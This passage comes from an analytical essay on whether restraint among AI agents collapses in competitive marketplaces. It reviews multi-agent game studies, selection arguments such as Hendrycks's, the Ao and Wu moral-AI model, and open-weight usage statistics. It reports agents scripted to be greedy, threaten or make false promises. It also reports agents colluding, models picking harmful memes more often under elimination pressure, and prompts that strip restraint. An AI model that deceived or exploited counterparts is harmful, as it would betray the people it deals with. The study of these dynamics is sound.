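Most of the fall in actual success comes directly from the simulator's reversals. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses two of them, three stag hunters remain and the hunt succeeds. If it reverses three, the hunt fails. If it reverses four, the hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four originally chose hare. An observer who saw only the executed actions would conclude that cooperation had collapsed once more than 40% of agents turned bad, even though in most hunts enough agents had still chosen stag for the hunt to succeed without the reversals.

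The fall from 97% to 78% is the closest result here to unraveling, and it is small. Honest agents, whose choices the simulator did not reverse, chose stag less often as reversals became more common and more often when more of the earlier public choices had been stag. Liu and colleagues note that the 78% does not show what would have happened without reversals, because agents had already reacted to false records. They also had no fully honest groups of five for comparison.

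The agents arguably reacted too little. Honest agents earned 1.70 on average with three reversals and 1.44 with four, but would have earned 2 by always hunting hare. One reason may be that the games lasted at most four rounds. Another may be the prompt, which told agents that their goal was "to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium", whereas El Mir and colleagues told theirs to maximize their personal scores. The two studies also used different models and success rules, so it is impossible to say which of these factors made the second set of agents more persistent.

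### One greedy agent and a shared resource

When agents share a resource, one agent can leave less for everyone in later rounds, whereas each round of a stag hunt starts afresh. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation of agents sharing a resource. In its best-known version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. They discuss their plans each month, and the fish left after the catch double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

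Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim with four agents over 12 months and made one of them uncooperative. They wrote plans for six kinds of conduct, including greed, threats and false promises. The results, averaged over all six, were:

| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
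| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models reliably sustained the resource when no uncooperative agent was present. With the other models, the resource often collapsed even without one, and adding one made it collapse sooner.

Even for the GPT models, the damage could be mechanical. In the cooperative runs their agents took 10 tons a month each. One of the greedy plans was to take 25. Simple arithmetic gives the outcome for different responses by the other three:

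| Monthly catch of each of the other three | Stock at the start of each month | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tons | 100, 100, 100, … | Lasts indefinitely |
| 10 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Gone in month 4 |
| 15 tons | 100, 60 | Gone in month 2 |

The fishery would collapse in the fourth month even if the others behaved as before. They could have saved it by taking 8 tons each, but this would have rewarded the greedy agent with three times their own catch. If they had responded by taking more, the fish would have been gone in two months.

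According to Kulshreshtha and colleagues, greedy agents caused some of the fastest collapses, in much less than four months. Either these agents took more than 25 tons or the others increased their catches. The study does not report the others' catches separately, so it is unclear how much of the collapse was due to unraveling.

Piatti and colleagues had earlier tried a milder test. Four GPT-4o agents fished for three months before a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 8 of 15 (53%) to 5 of 15 (33%). In at least one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that stronger models could lead weaker ones in a mixed group to behave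 more like them.

Persuasion can work on such a newcomer because even a selfish agent earns more in the long run if the fish survive. The newcomer is adaptive, in the terms used for users. The uncooperative agents in the later study followed plans, some of which ruled out any compromise, so they were more like permanently unrestrained agents, and talking would do little to change them.

### Early success and early failure

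Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether imitation could bring back behavior that training had discouraged. Eight copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B decided three times in a row whether to "collude". If enough of them did, capital grew by 20%; otherwise, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The researchers varied the number of colluders needed for success (two, four, six or eight) and used two training methods to make the model avoid colluding.

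When collusion required four agents to succeed, 77% of the untrained agents colluded at first. One training method reduced this to 57% and the other to 36%. Over the next rounds, collusion increased when success required two or four agents and decreased, often to almost nothing, when it required six or eight. In one group of trained agents where success required four, five agents colluded at first, then seven, then all eight.

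This resembles a recovery of restraint more than a loss of it, despite the paper's title. Collusion is the risky action, with the higher payoff if enough others join, as in a stag hunt. In a sample prompt, colluding means investing in a shared pool, and everyone's capital grows if enough people invest, so nobody is exploited. Han and colleagues had trained the agents to prefer the safe choice, but early success drew the agents away from it.

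The agents seem to have copied success rather than calculated payoffs. Under the rules in that prompt, an eighth investor gains nothing by investing once seven others have, yet all eight did. Varying the reward for success from a quarter of the loss from failure to four times that loss mattered less than how many colluders were needed. If agents respond to dishonesty in the same way, a few early lies that visibly succeed might make lying spread further than its average payoff would suggest.

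The experiment is small, however. All three initial percentages correspond to whole numbers of agents out of 56, which suggests that each version of the model was tested in seven groups of eight. Whether a group starts with three or four colluders can determine how it behaves throughout the experiment, and a few such groups can change the averages considerably.

### Newer models that barely react

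Some newer models hardly respond to each other, although all these studies assume that agents do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, a fair share of 20 per player, the players kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they risked losing it all.

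The researchers placed each of five models in a group with five scripted players that never contributed. This put the target out of reach, so the best response was to contribute nothing. No model did so consistently. A model could not know at first that its partners would never contribute, but after about six rounds, the group could no longer reach the target even if everyone contributed the maximum. The next table separates contributions made before that point from those made after it.

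| Model | Units contributed while success still seemed possible | Units contributed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Qwen and Grok each gave about 30 units, 50% more than a fair share, to a group in which no other member gave anything. Such agents would not stop cooperating on their own, but their users would lose heavily as a result.

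In mixed groups, one member's shortfall could also make the whole group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents contributed exactly 120 units and always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, mostly because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, even though the Gemini agents cooperated to the end. Groups of Claude Haiku agents, which contributed slightly more than their fair shares, could still reach the target after the same replacement.

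One sentence in the prompt could change a model's behavior more than its partners did. When there was no risk of losing money, so contributing was pure waste, Claude Haiku still gave 18 units under a neutral prompt. It gave 0.3 when Huynh and colleagues added that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Gemini's contribution fell from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7. A user may therefore be able to remove some agents' restraint with an instruction, without changing the model.

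### From an agent's reaction to a user's decision

None of these experiments can show what share of defectors would make cooperation break down in a marketplace. In a group of four or five, one defector is a quarter or a fifth of the members, so the experiments could not test whether 5% or 10% would be enough. The groups also stayed together throughout a game, and members could not refuse a partner or find a better one. Both features make a defector more damaging than it would be among users who can deal with someone else.

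The payoffs in the stag hunts differ from those of restraint, and this difference may work in the other direction. Hunting hare earned the same number of points whatever the others did, so a defector gained nothing from its partners' trust. In El Mir and colleagues' game, a defector earned 3 points when it could have earned 10. An unrestrained agent in Example A does gain from trust, so it has a reason to look for trusting partners and keep them trusting.

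Most of the models are also well behind those in use in late 2026, and none of the studies tested the strongest ones. GPT-4o's behavior depended on the other members of its group, and prompts made a large difference, so it would be unwise to assign any model a permanent threshold.

The largest difference between the experiments and the use of AI agents is who makes the decision. In the experiments, a model reacts to what it has just seen, whereas a user of AI agents reviews results over many deals and can change the agent's instructions or replace it. If agents persist in restraint, as Qwen and Llama mostly did, users determine how quickly behavior changes, and restraint can last as long as they think it worthwhile. The earlier calculations with p* apply directly to that case.

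If agents give up by themselves, restraint could collapse before any user has made a decision. Suppose that every adaptive agent drops restraint for good, toward everyone, the first time a counterpart exploits it. An agent then stays restrained through a deal only if its counterpart is restrained too, so the restrained share is squared with each deal. After t deals it is

(1 − u)^(2ᵗ)

With only 5% of agents permanently unrestrained, the restrained share falls from 95% to 66% after three deals and to 19% after five. The limit for Example A is 33% unrestrained, but this population would pass its tipping point after three deals because the agents react to a single bad experience instead of comparing average payoffs.

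Mixtral and DeepSeek behaved this way within their groups, but nobody has shown that models carry the reaction over to new counterparts. The experimenters erased the agents' memories after every game. An agent that starts each deal with no memory of earlier ones, or keeps separate records for each counterpart, would avoid this kind of collapse. A user who lets an agent learn from all its deals might want to check how many bad deals it takes before the agent starts deceiving honest counterparts.

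## What happens when users choose between restrained and unrestrained agents

Users can replace an agent that earns them too little, so if unrestrained agents earn more, restraint could disappear from a marketplace even without any agent changing its behavior. Whether they earn more depends on what counterparts can see, how many agents deal with each other at once and what exploitation costs the user.

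### The argument that competition favors fewer constraints

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favor agents with weaker constraints. Natural selection needs variation, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet these conditions because companies will adapt them to different purposes, build new ones from old ones, and copy the designs that work. He expects the most successful designs to be selfish, meaning they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

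Hendrycks argues, in part, that restraint limits an agent's options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law on the few occasions when doing so would benefit the rival and nobody would notice. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

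Critics replied that people do the selecting. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked for a formal model of which AIs people choose and predicted that people would favor AIs that please them, at least at first. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply, compares the process to domestication and argues that if people select AIs for docility and obedience, even a highly competitive market need not favor selfish ones.

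These objections apply more strongly to how an agent treats its own user than to how it treats counterparts. An agent can obey its user perfectly and lie to everyone else. Some users would dislike such an agent, but others would like it.

Selection can also remove a good trait unintentionally. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on one model and differed only in their instructions. Every answer earned 100 units, and when an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell to 10% in a market that charged agents for the length of their output. Nothing in the second market rewarded wrong answers, but short answers were cheaper and more often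 wrong. Restraint could disappear in a similar way if it made agents slower or more expensive to run.

Hendrycks's point about options doesn't always hold when agents deal with each other. Extra options can't hurt an agent that uses them well, as long as its counterpart behaves the same either way. But a counterpart may treat an agent better if it can see that the agent is unable to exploit it, and the constraint then benefits the user.

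### A constraint that others can see

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models users who choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an "unconstrained AI", which can cooperate or defect as its user prefers. An unconstrained AI may still act with restraint, because its user may want it to cooperate, so "flexible" is a less confusing name for it. Users meet at random and choose their AIs at the same time. Each then sees which AI the other has, and users with a flexible AI decide whether to cooperate.

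The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish users care only about these numbers, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which adds a bonus b = 3 and makes it worth 6 to them. For them the game is a stag hunt, because 6 is more than the 5 they would get by exploiting a cooperator. Their break-even share is

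p* = (P − S) / ((R + b − T) + (P − S)) = 1/2

Users can't tell what kind of user they are dealing with. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators therefore cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, and even then universal defection remains an equilibrium. If they make up less than half, everyone defects and earns 1, including the users who would have liked to cooperate.

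The moral AI lets a conditional cooperator show that cooperation is safe. When conditional cooperators are less than half of the population, one of them can expect these payoffs, including the bonus:

| Counterpart | With the moral AI | With the flexible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone using the moral AI | 6 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator with the flexible AI | 6 | 1 |
| Selfish user with the flexible AI | 0 | 1 |

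The moral AI gains 5 when it meets a conditional cooperator who would otherwise have defected out of caution, and loses 1 when it meets a selfish user. Selfish users never adopt it, because doing so would mean giving up the chance to exploit others.

Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population and m the share of them who adopt the moral AI. Adopting it is worthwhile as long as 5x(1 − m) is larger than 1 − x. If nobody has adopted it yet, this requires x to be above one sixth. As more conditional cooperators adopt it, fewer cautious ones remain to be won over, and adoption stops when the gain equals the loss:

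m = 1 − (1 − x)(P − S) / (x(R + b − P))

When 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, the share of them who have the moral AI, m, is 1 − 0.6/2, or 70%. That is 28% of all users. The other conditional cooperators keep the flexible AI, cooperate with anyone who has the moral AI, and defend themselves against everyone else.

The cutoff of one sixth comes from the formula (P − S)/(R + b − S). Without the bonus, this is the earlier formula for the share at which restrained users start to earn more than they would if no one were restrained. A visible constraint can therefore get restraint started once it benefits restrained users, at a much smaller share than restraint would need to sustain itself if the constraint were hidden. Likewise, if adaptive users in Example A can react to what they see before a deal, some of them would adopt a visibly restrained agent as long as permanently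 unrestrained agents made up less than 56% of the population, compared with the usual limit of 33%. In Example B the limit would rise from 60% to 71%.

### Why adoption erodes itself

In Ao and Wu's model, the kind of user that earns more slowly becomes more common. Only the material payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 count for this purpose. The bonus makes conditional cooperators want to cooperate, but it doesn't help them multiply. Their formulas give these average material payoffs:

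| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish users' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40%, both groups earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish users benefit far more because they receive 5 whenever they meet a moral AI. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and demand for the moral AI falls with it. The share stops falling at one sixth, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again.

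Without the moral AI, the same population would have stayed at 40%, because everyone would have defected and selfish users would have had nobody to exploit. The moral AI brings a period of cooperation but leaves the population much further from the 50% it needs to cooperate without help.

Ao and Wu note that this resembles Hendrycks's conclusion but reverses the reasoning. In their account, users want the moral AI because it is constrained, but it disappears because its success helps people who don't use it.

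How seriously to take this depends on what the bonus stands for. If it is only a good feeling, it makes sense to leave it out of the material payoffs. If cooperation also brings repeat customers or a better reputation, part of the bonus is material, and selfish users would want that part too. If the whole bonus is material, everyone's material payoffs are those of a stag hunt. Then, in Example A without any permanently unrestrained agents, the first user with a visibly restrained agent would earn 10 instead of 5, because every counterpart would respond with restraint. Nobody would gain by exploiting that user, so the spread of restrained agents would not undermine itself.

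The model also does not predict how long the erosion takes. People's preferences may change over decades, while people may replace their AI agents every few months. Erosion could be faster among companies if those that lose money by being restrained close down.

### When others miss the constraint or users can get around it

Adoption undermines itself less if counterparts sometimes fail to notice the moral AI. An unseen constraint still prevents its user from defecting but doesn't lead counterparts to cooperate. If counterparts notice it with probability ρ, the cutoff becomes (P − S)/(ρ(R + b − S)). Ao and Wu prove this for ρ above one third with these payoffs. An AI that occasionally lets its user defect has the opposite effect, provided this happens rarely enough for others to keep trusting it. The user still benefits from that trust but sometimes avoids being exploited or exploits someone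 else.

| Change to the model | Conditional cooperators needed before anyone adopts |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Counterparts notice the moral AI 80% of the time | 20.8% |
| Counterparts notice it 50% of the time | 33.3% |
| The constraint fails in 10% of deals | 15.5% |
| The constraint fails in 20% of deals | 14.3% |

With a higher cutoff, the moral AI comes into use in fewer populations, but where it does, more conditional cooperators remain after it disappears. If counterparts notice the moral AI half the time, a population that starts with 40% conditional cooperators ends up with a third instead of a sixth.

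Real agents are probably closer to the rows with poor visibility. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, under which an agent publishes a card listing details such as its identity, provider and version. The card does not certify any limits on the agent's conduct.

### A right to refuse

Conditional cooperators lose out in the basic model partly because they have to deal with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also consider users who can refuse a deal after seeing the other side's AI. If either user refuses, both receive a fixed payoff and do not look for another counterpart.

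Everyone, including selfish users, can now end up with the moral AI. If users of the moral AI refuse all others, a selfish user who wants to trade has to adopt it too. All users then earn 3, so selfish users have no advantage and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling.

The stability of this outcome can be calculated from their payoffs. If a refused deal pays each side 0.5, a selfish user with the moral AI earns 3 from others who have it and 0.5 from everyone else. With the flexible AI, that user earns 0.5 from those with the moral AI, who refuse, and 1 from the rest. The right to refuse therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with R = 3, S = T = 0.5 and P = 1. Here p* is one sixth, so restraint survives until more than five sixths of users have the flexible AI.

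A population could still fail to reach that outcome. Ao and Wu show that other equilibria remain in which selfish users earn more. With the same refusal payoff, conditional cooperators may adopt the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish users trade only among themselves. If conditional cooperators are 10% of the population, they earn an average of 0.75 and selfish users earn 0.95, because the cooperators refuse nine deals out of ten. The cooperators' share can then fall even when it is below one sixth, where the basic model would have protected it. Restrained users do better if they lose little by refusing a deal, for instance because they can quickly find another partner.

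### Users who copy successful users

The users in Ao and Wu's model work out which AI is best for them. Willis and colleagues instead simulated 512 users who copy one another. In earlier models, such copying could help either outcome. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes. Cooperative users prompted their model for a strategy that was, for example, "altruistic" or "prosocial", and selfish users prompted it for one that was, for example, "opportunistic". The model described a strategy in words and then translated it into a program, which played the games.

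The groups played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the common-pot game from the first section, players either contribute a unit or keep it.
- In the threshold game, everyone receives two units if at least half of the group contributes. Players who don't contribute also keep one unit.
- In the resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back. Harvesting hard doubles a player's catch for the round but leaves less to regrow.

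After four games, each user compared total earnings with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Differences in earnings had only a modest effect on copying. With earnings scaled from 0 to 1, a user copied someone with equal earnings half the time, and a user with the worst possible result copied one with the best possible result 73% of the time. Small random changes kept every combination of model and attitude in use. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total earnings, scaled from the lowest the rules allow (0%) to the highest (100%).

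| Game | Groups of 4: cooperative prompts | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: cooperative prompts | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did badly in all three games. In the common pot, they earned about 1.04 units per player in each round, compared with 1 if nobody had contributed and 2 if everybody had. In the threshold game they scored 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. A group with no contributors scores above zero because zero represents the worst possible result, which is to fall one contributor short and waste all the other contributions.

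Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some happened to contain only cooperative agents, whose high earnings led others to copy them. If so, luck should have mattered less when users played more games before comparing earnings. But raising the number of games from four to 16 changed the share of cooperative prompts by at most two percentage points.

A simpler explanation is that a player gains less from selfishness in a small group. A player who contributes a unit to the pot loses half a unit on balance in a group of four but 0.97 units in a group of 64. In the resource game, a player who harvests hard for all 20 rounds while the other three hold back earns about 15% more than by holding back too. In a group of 64, that player would earn almost twice as much as by holding back. If this is the reason, restraint is more fragile when many agents share one service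 than when agents bargain in pairs.

A cooperative prompt also doesn't guarantee a restrained agent, and the mix of models can matter as much as what users ask for. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the share of cooperative prompts in the resource game fell to 12% in groups of four, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini with a selfish prompt, and in small groups those agents conserved the resource. Among groups of 64, even those made up entirely of Gemini agents with cooperative prompts achieved only half of the possible welfare.

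Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks, not as a forecast, because the users they model have no brand loyalty or switching costs and care only about their earnings. Stronger imitation generally reduced the share of cooperative prompts, and weaker imitation raised it to between 23% and 36% in groups of 64.

### When exploitation carries a penalty

None of the simulated users faced a fine or a ban. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a market with penalties and found that less harmful agents tended to do better. Ten models competed by picking internet memes about news events and posting them to online communities, where posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that used slurs or presented false claims about a public figure as fact.

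| Final rank | Model | Harmful picks | Final karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 22% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 22% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 68,781 |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 50% | 54,465 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 53,231 |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 29% | 52,913 |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 63% | 51,886 |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 46% | 50,827 |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 88% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 92% | 32,465 |

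The ranking may partly reflect skill, because weaker models could be worse at choosing memes and communities in general. But Sakib and colleagues also estimated how much karma each agent would have earned if each of its harmful picks had instead received that agent's average for good, harmless humor. Nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma.

The penalties explain why. If b is a meme's basic appeal, a post in the right community earned 6b. The simulation removed 30% of harmful posts, and a removed post lost 4b instead. A harmful meme was therefore worth on average

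0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

or half as much as a harmless one of equal appeal. Harmful memes had slightly more appeal, but not nearly enough to make up for this. The best harmful option had a lower expected value than the best harmless one in all 98 events that the researchers used. With a removal rate of 10%, it would still have been worse in 70 of them, and in the median event the two would have been equal at about 9%. With no removals at all, the harmful option would have been the better choice in most events. So the tournament shows that restraint can win when a marketplace punishes harm often enough, and the designers had set the punishment at that level.

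It also weakens Hendrycks's argument about options. An agent free to do harm earns at least as much as a constrained one only if it can tell when harm is profitable. These agents were told that offensive posts had a 30% chance of removal, but they still chose harmful memes too often. A rule against harmful memes would have made most of them more profitable. In a separate test with three of the models, Sakib and colleagues raised the stated chance of removal to 50%, and the models did not choose harmful memes any less often.

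In the tournament, agents picked a harmful meme 63% of the time after a round with a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. The removals may not have caused this difference, because the models that chose harmful memes most often also had more posts removed, and so account for a disproportionate share of the rounds that followed removals.

Penalties that fail to change an agent's behavior may still change which agents people use. Anyone who picked a model by its karma would have chosen Qwen3-235B or GPT-5.1 and avoided the Gemma models, even if they didn't care about harm. The tournament did not include users who could switch, so it did not test whether they would notice the difference. Noticing would be harder if their results depended mostly on luck or if most deceptions went undetected.

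Competition for survival can also make agents more harmful before any selection takes place. In the single-agent version, all ten models chose harmful memes more often when prompted to reach a karma target or face elimination, by an average of 15 percentage points. In a more controlled test of three models, a higher target or threatening language alone did not have this effect, but adding an elimination rule raised harmful picks from 30% to 39%. An agent whose user threatens to replace it might react similarly, even if exploiting others brings no benefit.

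It also matters whether penalties fall on agents separately or all at once. In MemeEconomy, each harmful post ran its own risk of removal. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study the opposite case, in which all copies of an agent face the same conditions at once. In their example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Only copies that do what the environment rewards leave successors. An agent whose copies always put the task first will do well for a few generations and then disappear. The fastest-growing population has 80% of its copies put the task first and 20% follow the rule. A marketplace that periodically banned all known exploiters on the same day would resemble this model, though the exploiters would appear to be winning between bans.

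### Why a decline is not always a tipping point

Restraint can disappear in a stag hunt that starts below the threshold p*. It can also disappear, whatever the starting point, in a prisoner's dilemma or a social dilemma, where a larger group faces the same conflict between individual and common interest. We therefore can't tell from the final figures alone whether there was a threshold.

| Game | When restraint pays a user | Type of game |
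|---|---|---|
| Ao and Wu, selfish users | Never | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Ao and Wu, conditional cooperators | When at least half of counterparts cooperate | Stag hunt |
| Ao and Wu, with refusals that pay 0.5 | When at least a sixth of users have the moral AI and refuse others | Stag hunt |
| Willis and colleagues, common pot | Never within a round | Social dilemma |
| Willis and colleagues, threshold | Only when one contribution decides the outcome | Social dilemma with a threshold |
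| Willis and colleagues, shared resource | Never within a round, though it protects later harvests | Social dilemma |
| MemeEconomy | On average, whatever others do | Neither |

In a single round of the threshold game, not contributing is the better choice whatever share of the population contributes, so there is no tipping point, even though success requires half of the group to contribute. A contributor gives up one unit, and contributing brings them two units only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. Contributing is therefore better on average only if the chance of being decisive is above 50%. In randomly formed groups of four, that chance is never more than 44%, and in groups of 64 it is never more than about 10%.

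Repetition could in principle turn these games into stag hunts, as it did for the prisoner's dilemma with a chance of further deals, and some of the programs were conditional. In the common pot, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT agents dropped sharply when the share with cooperative prompts fell to around 40%, apparently because those agents contributed only while enough others did. This threshold describes how agents respond during a game and doesn't show that users would have gained by keeping their cooperative prompts when the share was above 40%.

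The runs don't show a tipping point for users either. If some of the 100 runs had ended with nearly everyone cooperative and others with nearly everyone selfish, the standard error of the average could have reached about five percentage points. Willis and colleagues report standard errors of one or two points at most, so the runs ended with roughly similar levels of cooperation.

MemeEconomy cannot show a tipping point either, because an agent's earnings hardly depended on whether its rivals were harmful. Rivals affected earnings mainly through crowding. Agents that chose the same community in a round each lost 30% of their karma, and those that chose the same meme lost 15%. Harmless agents did well because of the removals, so their success does not show how they would fare against counterparts that exploit them.

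A direct test would give users stag hunt payoffs and start otherwise identical populations above and below p*, to see whether only those below it lose restraint. Repeating the test with some agents that users can never replace would measure the limit on u.

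## How many agents in use are unrestrained

Companies publish many figures on which AI models people use, measured in tokens, spending, customers and downloads. These figures don't give the chance that the next counterpart's agent is unrestrained, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to stay restrained.

### Why busy agents count for more

That chance equals the unrestrained share of all agents only if every agent makes equally many deals. Suppose that a share s of agents are unrestrained and that each makes k times as many deals as a restrained one. Their share of a user's encounters is then

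sk / (sk + 1 − s)

| Unrestrained share of agents | 10 times as many deals | 100 times as many | 500 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 96% |

One unrestrained agent in a thousand is enough to reach the limit in Example A if it makes 500 times as many deals as the others.

Differences of that size are realistic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of a US congressional report, Airbnb's support assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Matching that would take 20,000 personal agents, if each dealt with four counterparts a day. There is no sign that Airbnb's assistant exploits anyone, but a single business of that size could change what users typically meet.

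Traffic from AI crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, is similarly concentrated. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that the nine busiest crawlers made about 88% of all AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026. The rest made 12%, up from 4% a year earlier. A count of crawlers, models or providers would weight them equally, however much each is used.

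### How widely people use open-weight models

The most detailed usage figures are for open-weight models, which matter here because their users can retrain them. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put open-weight models at 11% of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in April 2026 and 29% in June. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put the share at 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70%.

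The answer depends heavily on whether one counts tokens, spending or customers. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens but received less than 4% of spending. Only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran such a model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In August, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens and received an estimated 14% of spending.

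Tokens are also a poor measure of encounters. A coding job that uses ten million tokens counts as much in these figures as 1,000 deals of 10,000 tokens each, yet it may involve no counterpart. Users probably give a lot of this bulk work to cheap models.

Users of OpenRouter, another gateway, also favor open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models there by tokens in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. In the week ending November 22, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the gateway's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

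But gateways handle only part of the market's traffic. According to a16z's *State of AI*, OpenRouter processed a little over one trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while developers sent about 8.6 trillion a day directly to OpenAI. OpenRouter has since grown to about 30 trillion a day, but Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, announced in November 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion a day on customized models alone. Lambert (2026) reports that announcement in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

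People who use a gateway may be unusual too, since its main attraction is easy switching between models. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Even a complete list of who uses open-weight models would therefore not show which model handles a given deal.

### What the House chairmen's report adds

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two chairmen found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

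Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognized the underlying model. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than a trivial way. The committees call their three case studies (Anysphere, DoorDash and Airbnb) "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they can't be used to estimate the share of companies that use Chinese models.

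Bot Mutiny also quotes the report's broader figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the investigation, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026), had cited an estimate that Chinese models grew from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Neither figure measures how often agents encounter outsiders. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory as uses at the three companies. Of these, only customer assistance regularly brings an agent into contact with outsiders.

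The chairmen are concerned with national security, and a model's country of origin is no measure of how it treats counterparts. Nor is its being open-weight. The data company Databricks counts GPT-OSS and Gemma, which come from OpenAI and Google, as open-weight alongside the Chinese models. Each of the usage figures could miss the unrestrained share of encounters in either direction:

| Figure | Value | Why it could be too high | Why it could be too low |
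|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | over 70% | Many open-weight agents may be restrained, and much of their work involves no counterpart | Agents on closed models can exploit people too, and models on users' own computers bypass the gateway |
| Open-weight share of spending on the same gateway | 14% | Many open-weight agents may be restrained | These models are cheap, so a little money can pay for many deals |
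| Chinese share of open-model downloads | 41% | Many downloaded models may never deal with anyone | One download can serve any number of agents |
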